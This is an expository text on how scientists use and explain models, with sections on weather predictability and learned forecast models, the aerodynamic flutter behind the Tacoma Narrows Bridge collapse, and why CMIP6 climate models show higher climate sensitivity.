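In the 1960s the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that small errors in the starting data grow until a forecast is useless. At that point, the forecast differs from the real weather as much as two random days in the same season differ from each other. If the starting error is 1% of that difference and doubles every 1.5 days, it takes log₂(100), or about 6.6, doublings to reach the full difference, or about 10 days. Making the starting error ten times smaller adds log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings, which take about 5 days.

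A doubling time of 1.5 days is realistic. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) finds doubling times of about 33 to 37 hours in several learned weather models, in line with estimates from physics-based models.

If errors always doubled at the same rate, there would be no limit to how far ahead forecasters could predict, because each tenfold improvement in the starting data would add another 5 days. Lorenz argued in 1969 that small errors grow faster when they affect small patterns. A thundercloud can form within an hour, while a large storm takes days. Even if forecasters knew the large patterns perfectly, errors in the smaller ones would soon spread to them.

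For a simple calculation, we can assume that errors in patterns 2,500 km across take 5 days to spoil patterns 5,000 km across, and that each time both sizes are halved, this time falls to 63% of its previous value. The 63% figure comes from turbulence theory, in which an eddy's lifetime is proportional to its size to the power ⅔.

| Largest patterns with errors at the start | Time until 5,000 km patterns are spoilt |
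|---|---|
| 2,500 km | 5.0 days |
| 625 km | 10.1 days |
| 78 km | 12.7 days |
| 10 km | 13.3 days |
| Infinitely small | 13.5 days |

The steps add up to a finite total because each is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion. Observing everything down to 10 km instead of 78 km adds only about 14 hours to the forecast range, and even finer observations could add only a few hours more. The example illustrates the argument but does not measure the limit, because the 63% ratio fits weather patterns smaller than a few hundred kilometres better than larger ones.

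To estimate the real limit, researchers run a detailed model twice from starting conditions that differ by a tiny amount of noise, and treat one run as the true weather. In regions with thunderstorms, the difference grows enormously within the first day, then spreads to larger patterns. *What are the Ultimate Limits for Multi-scale Weather Predictability?* puts the practical limit in the middle latitudes at about 10 days, rising to about two weeks with a nearly perfect model and starting conditions. Other estimates are longer. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, cite experiments in which errors levelled off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. They also cite an estimate of about 23 days for the average of an ensemble of forecasts, in which random errors partly cancel.

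Lorenz did not prove that the real atmosphere has such a horizon, although Penn State quotes Kerry Emanuel, who worked on one of these studies, as saying he "proved" it. Vonich and Hakim point out that Lorenz's 1969 model left out the energy that storms draw from temperature contrasts, as well as processes that remove energy, and that Lorenz later accepted this criticism. The newer experiments include both, but they measure how errors grow in models. Žagar and Szunyogh also questioned the methods of the study Emanuel worked on, as *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) records.

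Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, a learned model that predicts the next six hours of weather from patterns in past data. For 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with what had happened, and computed how to alter each number in the starting data to reduce the error. They repeated this many times, first for two days of weather and then for longer periods. The altered starting data reduced the average error at ten days by 86%. For a smaller set of starting times, they tuned the starting data on 32 days of weather, and the forecasts still had some skill after 30 days.

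No one could have made these forecasts in advance, because finding the starting states required knowing the weather that followed. Some of the changes also compensated for faults in GraphCast. In Pangu-Weather, another learned model, the same starting states reduced the error by at most 21%. GraphCast also ran on a grid with cells about 100 km wide, so it contained no thunderstorms from which errors could spread to larger weather patterns. The study shows that some starting states lead to a month of fairly accurate weather in such a model, but it does not refute Lorenz's argument, which concerns errors in patterns too small for this model to contain.

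### Checking a forecast that gives a probability

If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast was not necessarily wrong. Only a series of forecasts can show whether the probabilities are any good. A common measure is the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability of rain, and o is 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, so lower is better.

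Suppose five of ten days are wet. A forecaster who always says 50% is off by 0.5 every day and scores 0.5² = 0.25. A colleague says 80% on five days, four of them wet, and 20% on the other five, one of them wet. She is off by 0.2 on eight days and by 0.8 on two, so she scores (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16.

Both forecasters are calibrated, which here means that it rains on 80% of the days when they say 80%, and likewise for every other probability they use. (Calibrating a model's parameters is a different thing.) The second forecaster's probabilities are more informative because they separate likely wet days from likely dry ones. More extreme probabilities do not always improve the score. If she had said 100% and 0% on the same days, she would have been completely wrong twice and scored 0.20.

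The score can be split into parts that show this:

Brier score = uncertainty − separation + miscalibration

The uncertainty is 0.25 for all three because half of the days were wet. The separation is the average squared difference between how often it rained in each group of days and how often it rained overall. For the second forecaster this is 0.3², or 0.09, and subtracting it from 0.25 gives her score of 0.16. The bolder version has the same separation, but its miscalibration adds 0.2², or 0.04, to the score.

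Ten days are far too few to establish calibration. Even if the chance of rain is 80% on each of five days, exactly four of them will be wet only about 41% of the time. Weather services can compare thousands of forecasts with how often it rained, so they can detect and correct overconfident probabilities from their ensembles. They therefore do not have to settle in theory whether their numbers are probabilities, unlike the hydrologists who disagree about GLUE's weights.

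They can also measure progress over a long period. The longest series of scores covers American forecasts of the pressure pattern several kilometres up and begins in the 1950s. In the part Lynch describes, which ends in 2004, three-day forecasts took about 15 years to become as good as 36-hour forecasts had been, a gain of about one day per decade. By the late 2010s, forecasts for the middle latitudes were useful up to about ten days ahead on average. If the limit is two weeks and progress continues at the same rate, forecasts will reach it in about 40 years.

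### Explaining a storm by computing it again

Meteorologists can intervene on a forecast, in Woodward's sense, by running it again with one thing changed. Lynch did this when he changed Richardson's starting data but kept the equations. They can also keep the starting data and add or remove a process.

Vonich and Hakim describe a case of the first kind, the heatwave that struck the Pacific Northwest in June 2021. Altering the starting data reduced GraphCast's ten-day error by 85%, and the same altered data improved Pangu-Weather's forecast about as much. The second result suggests that the error came from the usual starting data rather than from GraphCast, but it does not show that the altered data were correct. Symons and Boschetti (2012), in *How Computational Models Predict the Behavior of Complex Systems*, point out that a model can usually reach the same state from many different earlier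 ones, so working backward can be less reliable than working forward. Comparing the altered data with observations not used to produce them would be a good check.

Symons and Boschetti also argue that a model's value for explanation depends largely on how well it predicts. The braided-river model that Bokulich discusses is a counterexample, since it explains braiding without forecasting any particular channel. But their view better fits a weather model rerun with changed starting data. People have reason to trust the rerun because the same kind of model has predicted the outcome of so many real starting conditions.

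Charney and colleagues tried the second kind of experiment on one of their ENIAC forecasts. On 30 January 1949 a trough, an elongated area of low pressure, lay over eastern North America. Their forecast moved it correctly but missed the strong circulation that developed at its southern end. They noticed that the pattern of warm and cold air was out of step with the winds, which lets a storm gain energy, and that their single-level equation could not represent this. So they recomputed the initial rate of change in the pressure pattern with the effect of temperature included. East of the trough, the computed fall in pressure was now closer to the observed one in strength and position. The evidence is suggestive but weak, because they computed only the initial rate of change and got a good match only after ignoring temperature changes in the stratosphere. They had a physical reason for ignoring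 these changes, but did so after seeing that it improved the result.

The unusually severe storm that hit the eastern United States at Thanksgiving 1950 was a harder test. Forecasters had not predicted it well, and meteorologists believed that temperature contrasts had made it grow so quickly. The Princeton team computed it again with two- and three-level models, which include this process, and after some tuning the storm developed reasonably well. Lynch calls this success "something of a fluke". It had seemed to reveal both the cause of the storm and the way to forecast others like it, but the same kind of model then did worse than the single-level equation in everyday forecasting.

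Norman Phillips, another member of the Princeton project, later explained a large part of the forecast's error by running the storm again. His model had two levels and derived the winds from the pressure map by assuming a perfect balance of forces. Around a deep low, the real wind is slower than this because some of the force goes into bending the air's path, so the model's winds were too strong. When Phillips instead derived them from a stream function, a map whose contours the wind follows, the forecast improved markedly. Routine forecasts later improved as well. The rerun did not test whether the storm would have formed without the temperature contrasts, because both versions included them.

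## The Tacoma Narrows Bridge: explaining a failure without solving the airflow

Engineers know the equations for moving air, but wind breaks into swirls of many sizes around a bridge deck, and no one can compute all of them along a full-size bridge. Since the 1940s, engineers have designed long bridges mostly by measuring how air pushes on a small model of the deck. They began doing this seriously after the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State fell on 7 November 1940.

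### The collapse

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge was a suspension bridge with a main span of 853 m, and it had been open for four months when it collapsed. The deck was only 12 m wide, with a solid plate 2.4 m high along each edge, so the cross-section looked like a wide letter H. The deck often moved up and down a few feet in the wind while staying level from side to side, and people came to watch.

From about six o'clock that morning, the deck rose and fell about half a metre above and below its resting position, with eight or nine still points along its length. The wind reached about 19 m/s (42 mph). At around ten o'clock the deck suddenly began to twist, with the two halves of the span tilting in opposite directions. Frederick Farquharson, an engineering professor who was there to study the motion, measured one full twist every five seconds (0.2 Hz). The tilt reached 45 degrees, and soon after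 eleven the middle of the span broke and fell.

### Why resonance does not fit the twisting

Many textbooks blame resonance, which occurs when a force pushes an object repeatedly at the object's own natural frequency, as when someone pushes a child on a swing. The force supposedly came from vortices, spinning pockets of low-pressure air that break away alternately above and below a blunt object in a wind. They break away at a frequency of about

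f = St × U / D

where U is the wind speed and D is the depth of the deck. St, the Strouhal number, depends on the deck's shape and is about 0.11 to 0.13 here. With a wind of 19 m/s and a depth of 2.4 m, the frequency is about 0.9 to 1.0 Hz, nearly five times the frequency of the twisting. Vortices would break away at 0.2 Hz in a wind of about 4 m/s, which is a gentle breeze.

Witnesses recorded the bridge's up-and-down motion at about 0.6 Hz. Song, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Vertical and torsional vibrations before the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, simulated the air and the bridge together and found that vortices set off a vertical motion with roughly the observed wavelength and a frequency of 0.78 Hz. Resonance with vortices is therefore a reasonable explanation of the vertical motion that people had watched for months, but not of the twisting that destroyed the bridge.

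### Motion that feeds itself

In 1991 the engineers Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan published a paper to correct textbook accounts of the collapse. They argued that the twisting deck changed the airflow around it, and that the changed airflow pushed the deck further in the direction it was already moving. A steady wind can produce such a force. Green and Unruh, in *Tacoma Bridge Failure*, compare it to a violin bow, whose steady pull keeps a string vibrating.

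In the simplest version, the deck can only twist, and its angle θ obeys

θ″ + (b − a)θ′ + ω²θ = 0

Here θ′ is the speed of the twisting and θ″ its acceleration. The term with ω² describes how the structure springs back, and b describes the friction that takes energy out of the motion. The wind's contribution, a, depends on the wind speed. As lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show, the size of the swings changes in proportion to

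e^((a − b)t/2)

so the swings die away as long as a is smaller than b and grow once it is larger. If b − a is 0.02 per second, each swing shrinks to half its size in 69 seconds. If b − a is −0.02, it doubles in 69 seconds, and a tilt of 1 degree would reach 32 degrees in under six minutes, although other effects slow the growth of large swings. Engineers call this growth flutter. It starts at the critical wind speed, where the total damping, b − a, falls to zero.

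An experiment can separate flutter from resonance. If someone holds the deck still, vortices still break away at their usual frequency, but the force that drives flutter disappears because it depends on the deck's motion. A stronger wind generally makes flutter worse, but it moves the vortex frequency away from resonance. Within months of the collapse, a researcher at Caltech twisted a model of a short piece of the deck in a wind tunnel for the official investigation. Green and Unruh report that the damping turned negative at a critical wind speed and became steadily more negative as the wind increased.

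### Where the energy comes from

Billah and Scanlan's equation uses a measured quantity for the wind, much as Hodgkin and Huxley used measured conductances for the nerve membrane, so it does not show why the air pushes in time with the deck. The engineer Allan Larsen proposed a mechanism for this in 2000, based on simulations of the flow around the H-shaped deck.

Suppose the deck is level and its windward edge is rising. A vortex forms on top of that edge, and its low pressure pulls the edge up. The vortex then drifts across the deck at about a quarter of the wind speed. In a wind of 19 m/s, it crosses the 12 m deck in about 2.5 seconds, which is half of a full twisting cycle. It passes the middle after a quarter of a cycle, just as the deck reaches its greatest tilt and turns back. The leeward edge then starts to rise, and the vortex, now above that half, pulls it up. Throughout the crossing,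 the vortex pulls in the direction the deck is moving, so it adds energy to the twisting.

In a wind of 9.6 m/s, the vortex takes five seconds to cross the deck. While it is over each half, that half spends as long moving up as moving down, so the vortex's pushes add no net energy to the motion. In slightly slower winds, the vortex takes energy out of the motion. Larsen's account therefore gives a critical speed of about 10 m/s, in line with wind-tunnel measurements. He also replaced the solid plates with perforated ones in his simulations, which kept the vortices from forming and made the critical speed several times higher. In Woodward's terms, this intervention supports the claim that the vortices matter.

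Green and Unruh found a frame in the film of the collapse in which concrete dust traces a large vortex moving across the deck. But they found that Larsen's mechanism gives the wrong damping in strong winds, probably including the wind on the day of the collapse. In their own simulations at 19 m/s, a wide area of low pressure spreads behind the windward plate and contributes about as much as the vortex. Their formula combining the two effects fits the measured damping better, but they chose the relative weights by looking at their simulations, and they admit that the formula describes the flow poorly at some intermediate speeds.

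Research on a related problem also points to the windward edge. Parvathgari, Sahu and Nair (2026), in *Leading-edge energy transfer governs flutter onset of a pitching finite wing*, calculated where a tilting wing gains and loses energy. The upper front edge damps the motion in slow air but starts to add energy to it near the onset of flutter. A wing is not a bridge deck, so the comparison is limited. Energy also reaches the wing by other routes once the swings are large, so the cause of small swings need not be what limits large ones.

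### What started the twisting

Flutter explains why a small twist would grow, but not why the bridge moved up and down for about four hours before it twisted. The wind was well above 10 m/s for much of that time. In the simulation by Song and colleagues, twisting becomes the main motion little more than a minute after the wind starts. The simulation ignores friction in the structure, which may account for part of the difference, but it is very unlikely to account for a four-hour delay.

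One proposal is that something in the structure gave way. The engineer Tom Irvine reports that a support cable at mid-span snapped and left the deck unevenly loaded. If the cable had been holding back the twist, its failure would explain why the twisting took so long to begin and then began suddenly.

A group of mathematicians looks for the cause in the structure itself, even if no part of it broke first. Arioli and Gazzola (2015), in *Torsional instability in suspension bridges*, modelled the deck and cables with no wind and no friction. The cables do not pull back on the deck in proportion to its movement, which links the vertical motion to the twisting. A tiny twist stays tiny while the vertical motion is small, but above a threshold, energy passes quickly from the vertical motion into the twist. The threshold depends on the number of waves along the deck, which could explain why the bridge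 had survived larger movements with fewer waves in earlier months.

For the wave patterns seen that morning, the model's threshold is a deck movement of 3.3 to 3.8 m from lowest to highest point. Arioli and Gazzola think the film and the official report show movements of that size. But Green and Unruh give an amplitude of half a metre, which is only about 1 m from lowest to highest point, well short of the threshold.

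Song and colleagues tested the idea by adding wind to almost the same model of the structure. Twisting began to grow when the vertical motion had only about 1% of Arioli and Gazzola's threshold energy. When the team switched off the wind early, the twist stopped growing. When they restored the wind but prevented all vertical motion, the twist grew almost as fast as before. In their simulation, then, twisting at this low energy requires wind but not vertical motion.

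This is good evidence that wind alone could have made the deck twist, but it does not show what happened at ten o'clock. Scanlan himself wrote in 1978 that some "fortuitous condition" tipped the bridge into twisting, and Arioli and Gazzola cite this as a sign that the aerodynamic account is incomplete. They accept that wind drove the vertical motion and that a fuller account would need to include the air after the twisting began. The dispute is therefore mainly about what started the twisting. Engineers can prevent another such collapse without settling this if the critical wind speed is high enough, because small twists die away below that speed. This would not hold for a bridge that Arioli and Gazzola's mechanism could set twisting at lower wind speeds.

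### Flutter derivatives

Aircraft engineers could already calculate flutter for thin wings in the 1930s, because air follows the surface of a wing smoothly. In the late 1940s the engineer Friedrich Bleich applied their theory to the Tacoma bridge. Scanlan (2002), in *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity*, calls this a clear misapplication, since air breaks away from the edges of an H-shaped deck. Around 1970 Scanlan and his students kept the form of the wing equations but measured the numbers in them. For a deck that only twists, the turning force of the air on each metre is

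½ρU²B² [K A₂* (Bθ′/U) + K² A₃* θ]

where ρ is the density of air, B is the width of the deck, and K is ωB/U. A₂* and A₃* are flutter derivatives, coefficients that summarise how the air pushes back on a moving deck. A₂* gives the part of the force that follows the speed of the twisting, so it adds to the damping or reduces it. A₃* gives the part that follows the angle and acts like a change in stiffness. Both vary with K.

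Engineers measure them on a section model, a small-scale, rigid piece of deck in a wind tunnel. They can mount the model on springs, set it swinging and record how quickly the swings grow or die away, or they can drive it back and forth with a motor and measure the force. *Flutter stability of twin-box bridge decks* (2024) describes motor-driven tests in Denmark on a deck of two boxes with a 9 m gap between them, similar to that of the 1915 Çanakkale Bridge in Turkey.

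The coefficients have no units, so measurements on the model apply to the bridge as long as K is the same. At Tacoma, the wind travelled about eight deck widths during each twisting cycle. A model 0.3 m wide that completes two cycles a second matches this in a wind of 4.8 m/s.

### From a section model to a critical wind speed

Flutter starts when the wind adds as much energy as friction removes. In the equation for twisting alone, this happens when

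A₂* = 4ζI / (ρB⁴)

Here ζ is the damping ratio, a measure of the structure's friction, and I is the rotational inertia of each metre of bridge. The structural data in Arioli and Gazzola give an I of about 157,000 kg·m² for Tacoma. If ζ is 0.005, so that each swing in still air is about 3% smaller than the last, flutter starts when A₂* reaches 0.12.

Suppose a section model gave the following values, which are invented for illustration.

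| Deck widths the wind travels per twist | A₂* | Wind speed for a deck 12 m wide that twists at 0.2 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.02 | 7.2 m/s |
| 4 | 0.05 | 9.6 m/s |
| 5 | 0.15 | 12.0 m/s |
| 6 | 0.25 | 14.4 m/s |

A₂* reaches 0.12 at about 4.7 widths, so the critical wind speed is about 11 m/s. Doubling the friction raises it to about 14 m/s. Making the deck stiff enough to twist at 0.4 Hz, with the same mass, raises it from 11 to about 23 m/s. Engineers can therefore use the measured coefficients to predict the effects of changing friction, mass or stiffness, though nobody has worked out the airflow. They cannot use them to predict the effect of holes in the plates, because a different shape needs new measurements. Larsen's account of the vortices does address that question.

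Calculations for a real bridge include vertical motion and sometimes sway. With sway included, they require 18 flutter derivatives. A computer adds up the forces along the span for dozens of the bridge's natural patterns of vibration and finds the lowest wind speed at which a combination of them starts to grow. Scanlan reports that sway mattered for the Akashi-Kaikyo Bridge in Japan, then the longest suspension span in the world. Two groups predicted how a 1:100 model of the whole span would respond, and both predictions were accurate to well within 10%.

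Engineers then require the critical speed to exceed the strongest wind they expect at the site. If that wind is 50 m/s and they want a margin of 20%, the critical speed must be at least 60 m/s. If the calculated speed is 10% too high, flutter would start at about 55 m/s, and the bridge would still be safe. The margin also has to cover errors in the estimates of the strongest wind and of the friction, which engineers cannot measure until the bridge is built.

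Finished bridges provide a further check. Section models of the original Tacoma deck twisted violently in the wind tunnel, as the bridge had. A model of the Golden Gate Bridge did too, and Scanlan judged that bridge only marginally stable even after engineers added bracing under the deck in the 1950s. He also notes that no comparable disaster had occurred since 1940. This record is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the calculated critical wind speeds are accurate, because a bridge with a good margin never experiences winds that fast and would survive even if the calculation were somewhat wrong.

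### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether the computer solves the chosen equations correctly, from validation, which tests the model for a stated purpose. TU Delft's *Verification, Calibration and Validation* describes verification as checking that one has built the model right, and validation as checking that one has built the right model. Bleich's calculation could have passed verification, but it would have failed validation because it used a theory for wings.

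Song and colleagues checked their simulation by repeating it with coarser cells, and part of it with longer time steps, and got nearly the same motion. At wind speeds above 30 m/s, the deck in Green and Unruh's simulation gained less energy from the air than the trend at lower speeds suggested, but shorter time steps moved many of the results back towards the trend. They could not tell whether the shortfall was real or came from the computation. Until someone settles that, comparing those results with wind tunnel measurements would not show whether the equations are at fault.

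Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, argue that engineers can verify a computation with high confidence, and that validation is the main obstacle to trustworthy predictions. Sargent (1996), in *Verifying and Validating Simulation Models*, says a model is valid only within a stated range of conditions. This is a much weaker claim than the proof that Oreskes and colleagues consider impossible. He wants modellers to set the required accuracy at the start and check the model separately for each question it is used to answer. For example, the simulation by Song and colleagues came close to the recorded frequency of the twisting, at 0.19 Hz, but its frequency for the vertical motion was about a quarter too high.

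### Outside the tested range

Wind-tunnel tests cover only certain shapes, movements and wind conditions. Flutter derivatives apply only to small movements, so engineers can use them to predict when twisting will start to grow but not how a deck behaves at a tilt of 45 degrees. Some box-shaped decks also shed strong regular vortices of their own, and Scanlan warns that the derivatives then need careful interpretation. A rigid section model has no cables and no waves along its length, so it could not reveal the kind of instability that Arioli and Gazzola propose, though a model of the whole span might.

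Nearly all these tests also have a Reynolds number below the real range. This number compares the air's inertia with its viscosity, or internal friction, and it is much lower for a small model in a slow wind than for a bridge. Engineers usually reply that air separates from a deck at its sharp edges whatever the Reynolds number, so the forces should scale up correctly. Song and colleagues rely on this argument too, because even with a grid of about 13 billion points, they could compute the flow only by making the air about 300 times too viscous. Scanlan calls the argument a mostly unverified assumption. The match between the simulated and recorded twisting supports it for the Tacoma deck, which had sharp edges, but gives less support for a deck with rounded ones.

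A force that no wind-tunnel test includes can also make a bridge sway. The Millennium Footbridge in London opened in 2000 and closed almost at once because it swayed from side to side. *Self-oscillation* (2011) explains that people who try to walk straight on a swaying deck push it in the direction it is already moving. The pedestrians reduced the damping, as the wind had done at Tacoma, but more accurate measurements of the airflow around the deck would not have revealed the problem.

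## Climate models: explaining a simulation too complex to follow

A climate model computes winds and temperatures much as a weather forecast does, but it simulates decades or centuries and also includes the ocean, sea ice and land. Nobody can predict individual storms that far ahead, so researchers use the models to study averages, such as how much the world warms when carbon dioxide rises. The modules for the atmosphere, ocean and other components contain many parameterisations, including the formulas for clouds.

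Scientists wrote all of a climate model's code, but none of them can tell from reading it why the finished model warms by 5 °C rather than 3 °C. The philosopher of science Ryan O'Loughlin (2023) points out in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* that no single member of a development team fully knows how a modern model was built, tested and adjusted. Climate scientists therefore have to experiment on their own models to find out why the models behave as they do.

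### Held's gap

In *The Gap between Simulation and Understanding in Climate Modeling* (2005), the climate theorist Isaac Held warned that simulations of the climate were improving faster than scientists' understanding of it. Held thinks people understand a complex system mainly by relating it to simpler ones. Biologists can study bacteria, then fruit flies, mice and humans, and because these organisms share an evolutionary history, much of what biologists learn from the simple ones also applies to the complex ones. There is no such series of simpler Earths, so climate scientists have to build their own hierarchy of models and agree on which ones to study closely. Held suggested that a two-level model Norman Phillips built in 1956, which leaves out water vapour, could serve climate science as *E. coli* serves biology.

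Understanding also helps people improve the full models. Modellers can check the formula for radiation in clear air against much more detailed calculations. They have no equally good standard for storm clouds, so they try changes and keep the ones that help, which Held calls tinkering. For example, some models exaggerate a second band of tropical rain in the eastern Pacific. If modellers knew which part of the cloud formula affected this error most, they would waste less time on the others. Held also expects faster computers to make every full model obsolete, whereas people could keep learning from a good simple model for generations.

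The steps between models have to be small. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a "first law of climate modeling" in 1979, which was to make no more than one change at a time. Otherwise, nobody can tell which change caused a difference in the results.

### One result at four levels

Climate sensitivity is the global warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, research groups run the same experiments on their own full models. The models in its sixth round, CMIP6, have an average sensitivity of 3.9 °C.

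Global models with a simplified planet are one level below these. Held describes one by Dargan Frierson and others that has winds, water vapour and rain, but a uniform surface and no clouds. The vapour releases heat when it condenses but does not trap radiation, so researchers can study the first effect without the second. The model's tropical rain belts look quite different under three formulas for rising moist air. But the model cannot show how clouds affect climate sensitivity, and Held especially wanted simple models that could.

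The next level down is a single column of air, with no winds to carry heat from place to place. It can still include an important amplifying effect, in which warmer air holds more water vapour and the vapour traps more heat. In 1975 Schneider compared column models with a full model and, according to O'Loughlin, traced their different sensitivities partly to how they treated radiation and the layering of air at the poles.

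At the bottom is a single equation for the Earth's heat balance:

R = F + λT

Here R is the extra heat the Earth is gaining, in watts per square metre, F is the heat trapped by the added carbon dioxide, and T is the warming so far. λ is negative because a warmer Earth loses more heat to space. Warming stops when R reaches zero, at T = −F/λ.

Doubling carbon dioxide gives an F of about 3.7. A uniform body that radiates as much heat as the Earth, at −18 °C, loses about 3.8 watts more for each degree of warming, so λ is −3.8 and the Earth warms by about 1 °C. If extra water vapour weakens λ to −2, the warming is 1.9 °C. If changes in clouds and ice then weaken it to −1, the warming is 3.7 °C, close to the average of the full models. (The last two values of λ are round numbers for illustration.)

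We can use the equation to answer what-if questions that would be hard to answer by reading a full model's code. For instance, it shows that a small change in clouds affects warming more when λ is already weak. Weakening λ by 0.2 adds about 0.05 °C of warming if λ starts at −3.8, but 0.9 °C if it starts at −1. The equation does not determine λ, which depends on clouds, vapour and ice. For clouds, Held's hierarchy had few models of intermediate complexity between the equation and the full models.

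### Can an error belong to one module?

Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, doubt that scientists can ever take a full model apart in this way. Their main reason is what they call fuzzy modularity. The modules constantly exchange results while the model runs, so its behaviour comes from their interaction and is not the sum of their separate contributions.

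Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 3.0 °C. A new cloud formula alone raises it to 4.0 °C, a new formula for airborne particles alone raises it to 3.2 °C, and the two together raise it to 5.0 °C. The cloud formula adds 1.0 °C if the modellers introduce it first and 1.8 °C if they introduce it second, so no single figure is correct for its share of the total 2.0 °C increase.

The history of the code makes a climate model even harder to understand. Programmers use kludges, clumsy fixes that work without anyone fully understanding why. Other programmers then build on them, so removing a kludge later may disrupt seemingly unrelated parts. Lenhard and Winsberg conclude that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to tell how much each part contributes to a model's successes and failures. They therefore expect different models to keep producing different climate forecasts.

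As evidence, they point out that the early intercomparison projects set out to trace errors to particular components but mostly put off doing so. O'Loughlin replies that those projects compared dozens of models that differed in many ways at once. The first large project began in 1989 and involved 31 groups. Even if each group had understood its own model perfectly, tracing the differences between models to their causes would have been hard. The project also led to 26 follow-up studies of errors, and several of these found causes.

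O'Loughlin adds that it is unclear what would satisfy Lenhard and Winsberg. Scientists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) ran one model nearly 300 times to find out why new emissions data made its surface temperatures too high. They identified the formulas that produce clouds as the main cause. A sceptic could still ask whether these formulas caused all of the error or only half of it, and could ask the same about any diagnosis.

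Lenhard and Winsberg are right that exact shares may not exist, as the example with two formulas shows. But the new cloud formula in that example raises the sensitivity whichever formula comes first, and often a modeller needs to know only that. Diagnosis is much harder if a change raises the sensitivity in one version of a model and lowers it in another.

### Three kinds of understanding

O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, distinguish three ways of understanding a model. Instrumental understanding means knowing how well the model did on a test, such as its Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency. Statistical understanding means knowing which inputs go with which outputs. Component-level understanding means being able to attribute a success or an error to a part of the model. Someone could have the first two kinds of understanding of the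 two-store river models without knowing which store drains slowly, and so without knowing what paving would do.

O'Loughlin and colleagues accept that modularity is fuzzy and that component-level understanding comes in degrees, but they think climate scientists regularly achieve some of it. One of their cases is a 1995 study in which Gleckler and others used 15 atmosphere models to calculate how much heat the ocean would have to carry. In some models, the heat flowed towards the equator across much of the Southern Hemisphere, instead of towards the pole. The team suspected the simulated clouds. When they replaced the models' figures for how clouds affect radiation with observed ones, the heat flowed towards the pole. This is good evidence that the simulated clouds caused the error, although replacing a formula's output does not show what is wrong inside the formula.

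Another case concerns stratocumulus, the low sheets of cloud that cover large areas of ocean. In 2001 Grenier and Bretherton improved a formula for the air near the surface by representing the sharp jump in temperature and humidity at the cloud top more accurately and including the turbulence that arises as the cloud top cools. Many models adopted similar formulas and simulated these clouds better. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) could not tell whether changes in clouds would increase or reduce warming. By 2021 it had high confidence that they would increase it. O'Loughlin and colleagues attribute this partly to the better formulas, but that is harder to establish than the 1995 diagnosis because so much else changed over those twenty years.

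### Why the CMIP6 models warmed more

In August 2019 NCAR announced that its new model, CESM2, appeared to be "running hot" (Snider, 2019, *NCAR’s new climate model is running hot*). Several other new models did too. *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models* (Zelinka, Myers and colleagues, 2020) compared them with the models of the previous round, CMIP5.

| | CMIP5 | CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|
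| Models compared | 28 | 27 |
| Range of climate sensitivity | 2.1–4.7 °C | 1.8–5.6 °C |
| Average sensitivity | 3.3 °C | 3.9 °C |
| Average warming due to changes in clouds | 0.7 °C | 1.0 °C |
| Part of this due to clouds outside the tropics | 0.1 °C | 0.4 °C |

Ten of the new models had a climate sensitivity above 4.5 °C, the top of the range that scientists had long considered likely. The increase in the spread was statistically significant, but the rise in the average was not, partly because Zelinka and colleagues counted related models from the same centre as one.

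They obtained the sensitivities from experiments in which each group suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide and ran its model for 150 years. For each year they plotted the heat imbalance R against the warming T, and they drew a straight line through the points. The line starts at F, has slope λ, and reaches zero at the final warming. They halved that warming to get the sensitivity, which is the warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide. If F is 7.4 and λ is −1, the line reaches zero at 7.4 °C, so the sensitivity is 3.7 °C.

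To find out what had changed, they split λ into parts. They multiplied each model's changes in temperature, vapour and surface brightness by the known effect of each on radiation, then made corrections to isolate the effect of clouds. On average, only the cloud part differed much between the two rounds. They also calculated the effect of changing F or λ alone. The change in the average λ accounts for 0.33 °C of the 0.55 °C rise in average sensitivity (the averages in the table are rounded), and the change in F accounts for only 0.11 °C.

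Most of the difference came from low clouds outside the tropics, especially over the southern oceans. These clouds reflect sunlight, and in the new models they shrank more as the world warmed. Zelinka and colleagues then looked at runs with constant carbon dioxide, in which sea temperature varies naturally from year to year. In the older models, low clouds in the southern middle latitudes covered more area and held more water when the sea was warmer, but in the new models they changed little. The team used each model's sensitivity to these natural variations to predict how its clouds would respond to global warming, and the predictions correlated significantly with the models' actual responses.

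A plausible reason is that clouds in the new models contain more supercooled water, which is still liquid below 0 °C. Cloud ice tends to grow and fall out. In the older models, warming turned much of this ice into liquid, which stayed in the cloud longer and kept it bright, and this slowed the warming. Clouds in the new models have less ice to convert, so the effect is weaker.

Most of this evidence comes from statistical comparisons of models that differ in many ways. Changing a single model gives better evidence about the cause. Modellers had already increased the supercooled water in an earlier version of CESM to match observations, and its clouds' response to warming changed much as cloud responses did between CMIP5 and CMIP6. *Fixing High ECS Models* describes tests on CESM2 and other models in which scientists replaced formulas one by one. These tests also pointed to the more realistic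 cloud formulas as the cause.

Clouds are only part of the explanation, and Zelinka and colleagues warn that the cloud explanation may not fit every model. In CMIP5, the models with the weakest λ also had the weakest F, which kept their sensitivity down. Some CMIP6 models combine a weak λ with an average F. *Correlation Between Cloud Adjustments and Cloud Feedbacks Responsible for Larger Range* uses a different method to estimate F and also finds that the relationship between λ and F changed.

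### Tuning and compensating errors

Surprisingly, more realistic clouds could lead to a less plausible sensitivity. The real climate may be more sensitive than scientists had thought. Another possibility is that the excess ice in the older models had cancelled out some other error, which became visible when modellers corrected the ice.

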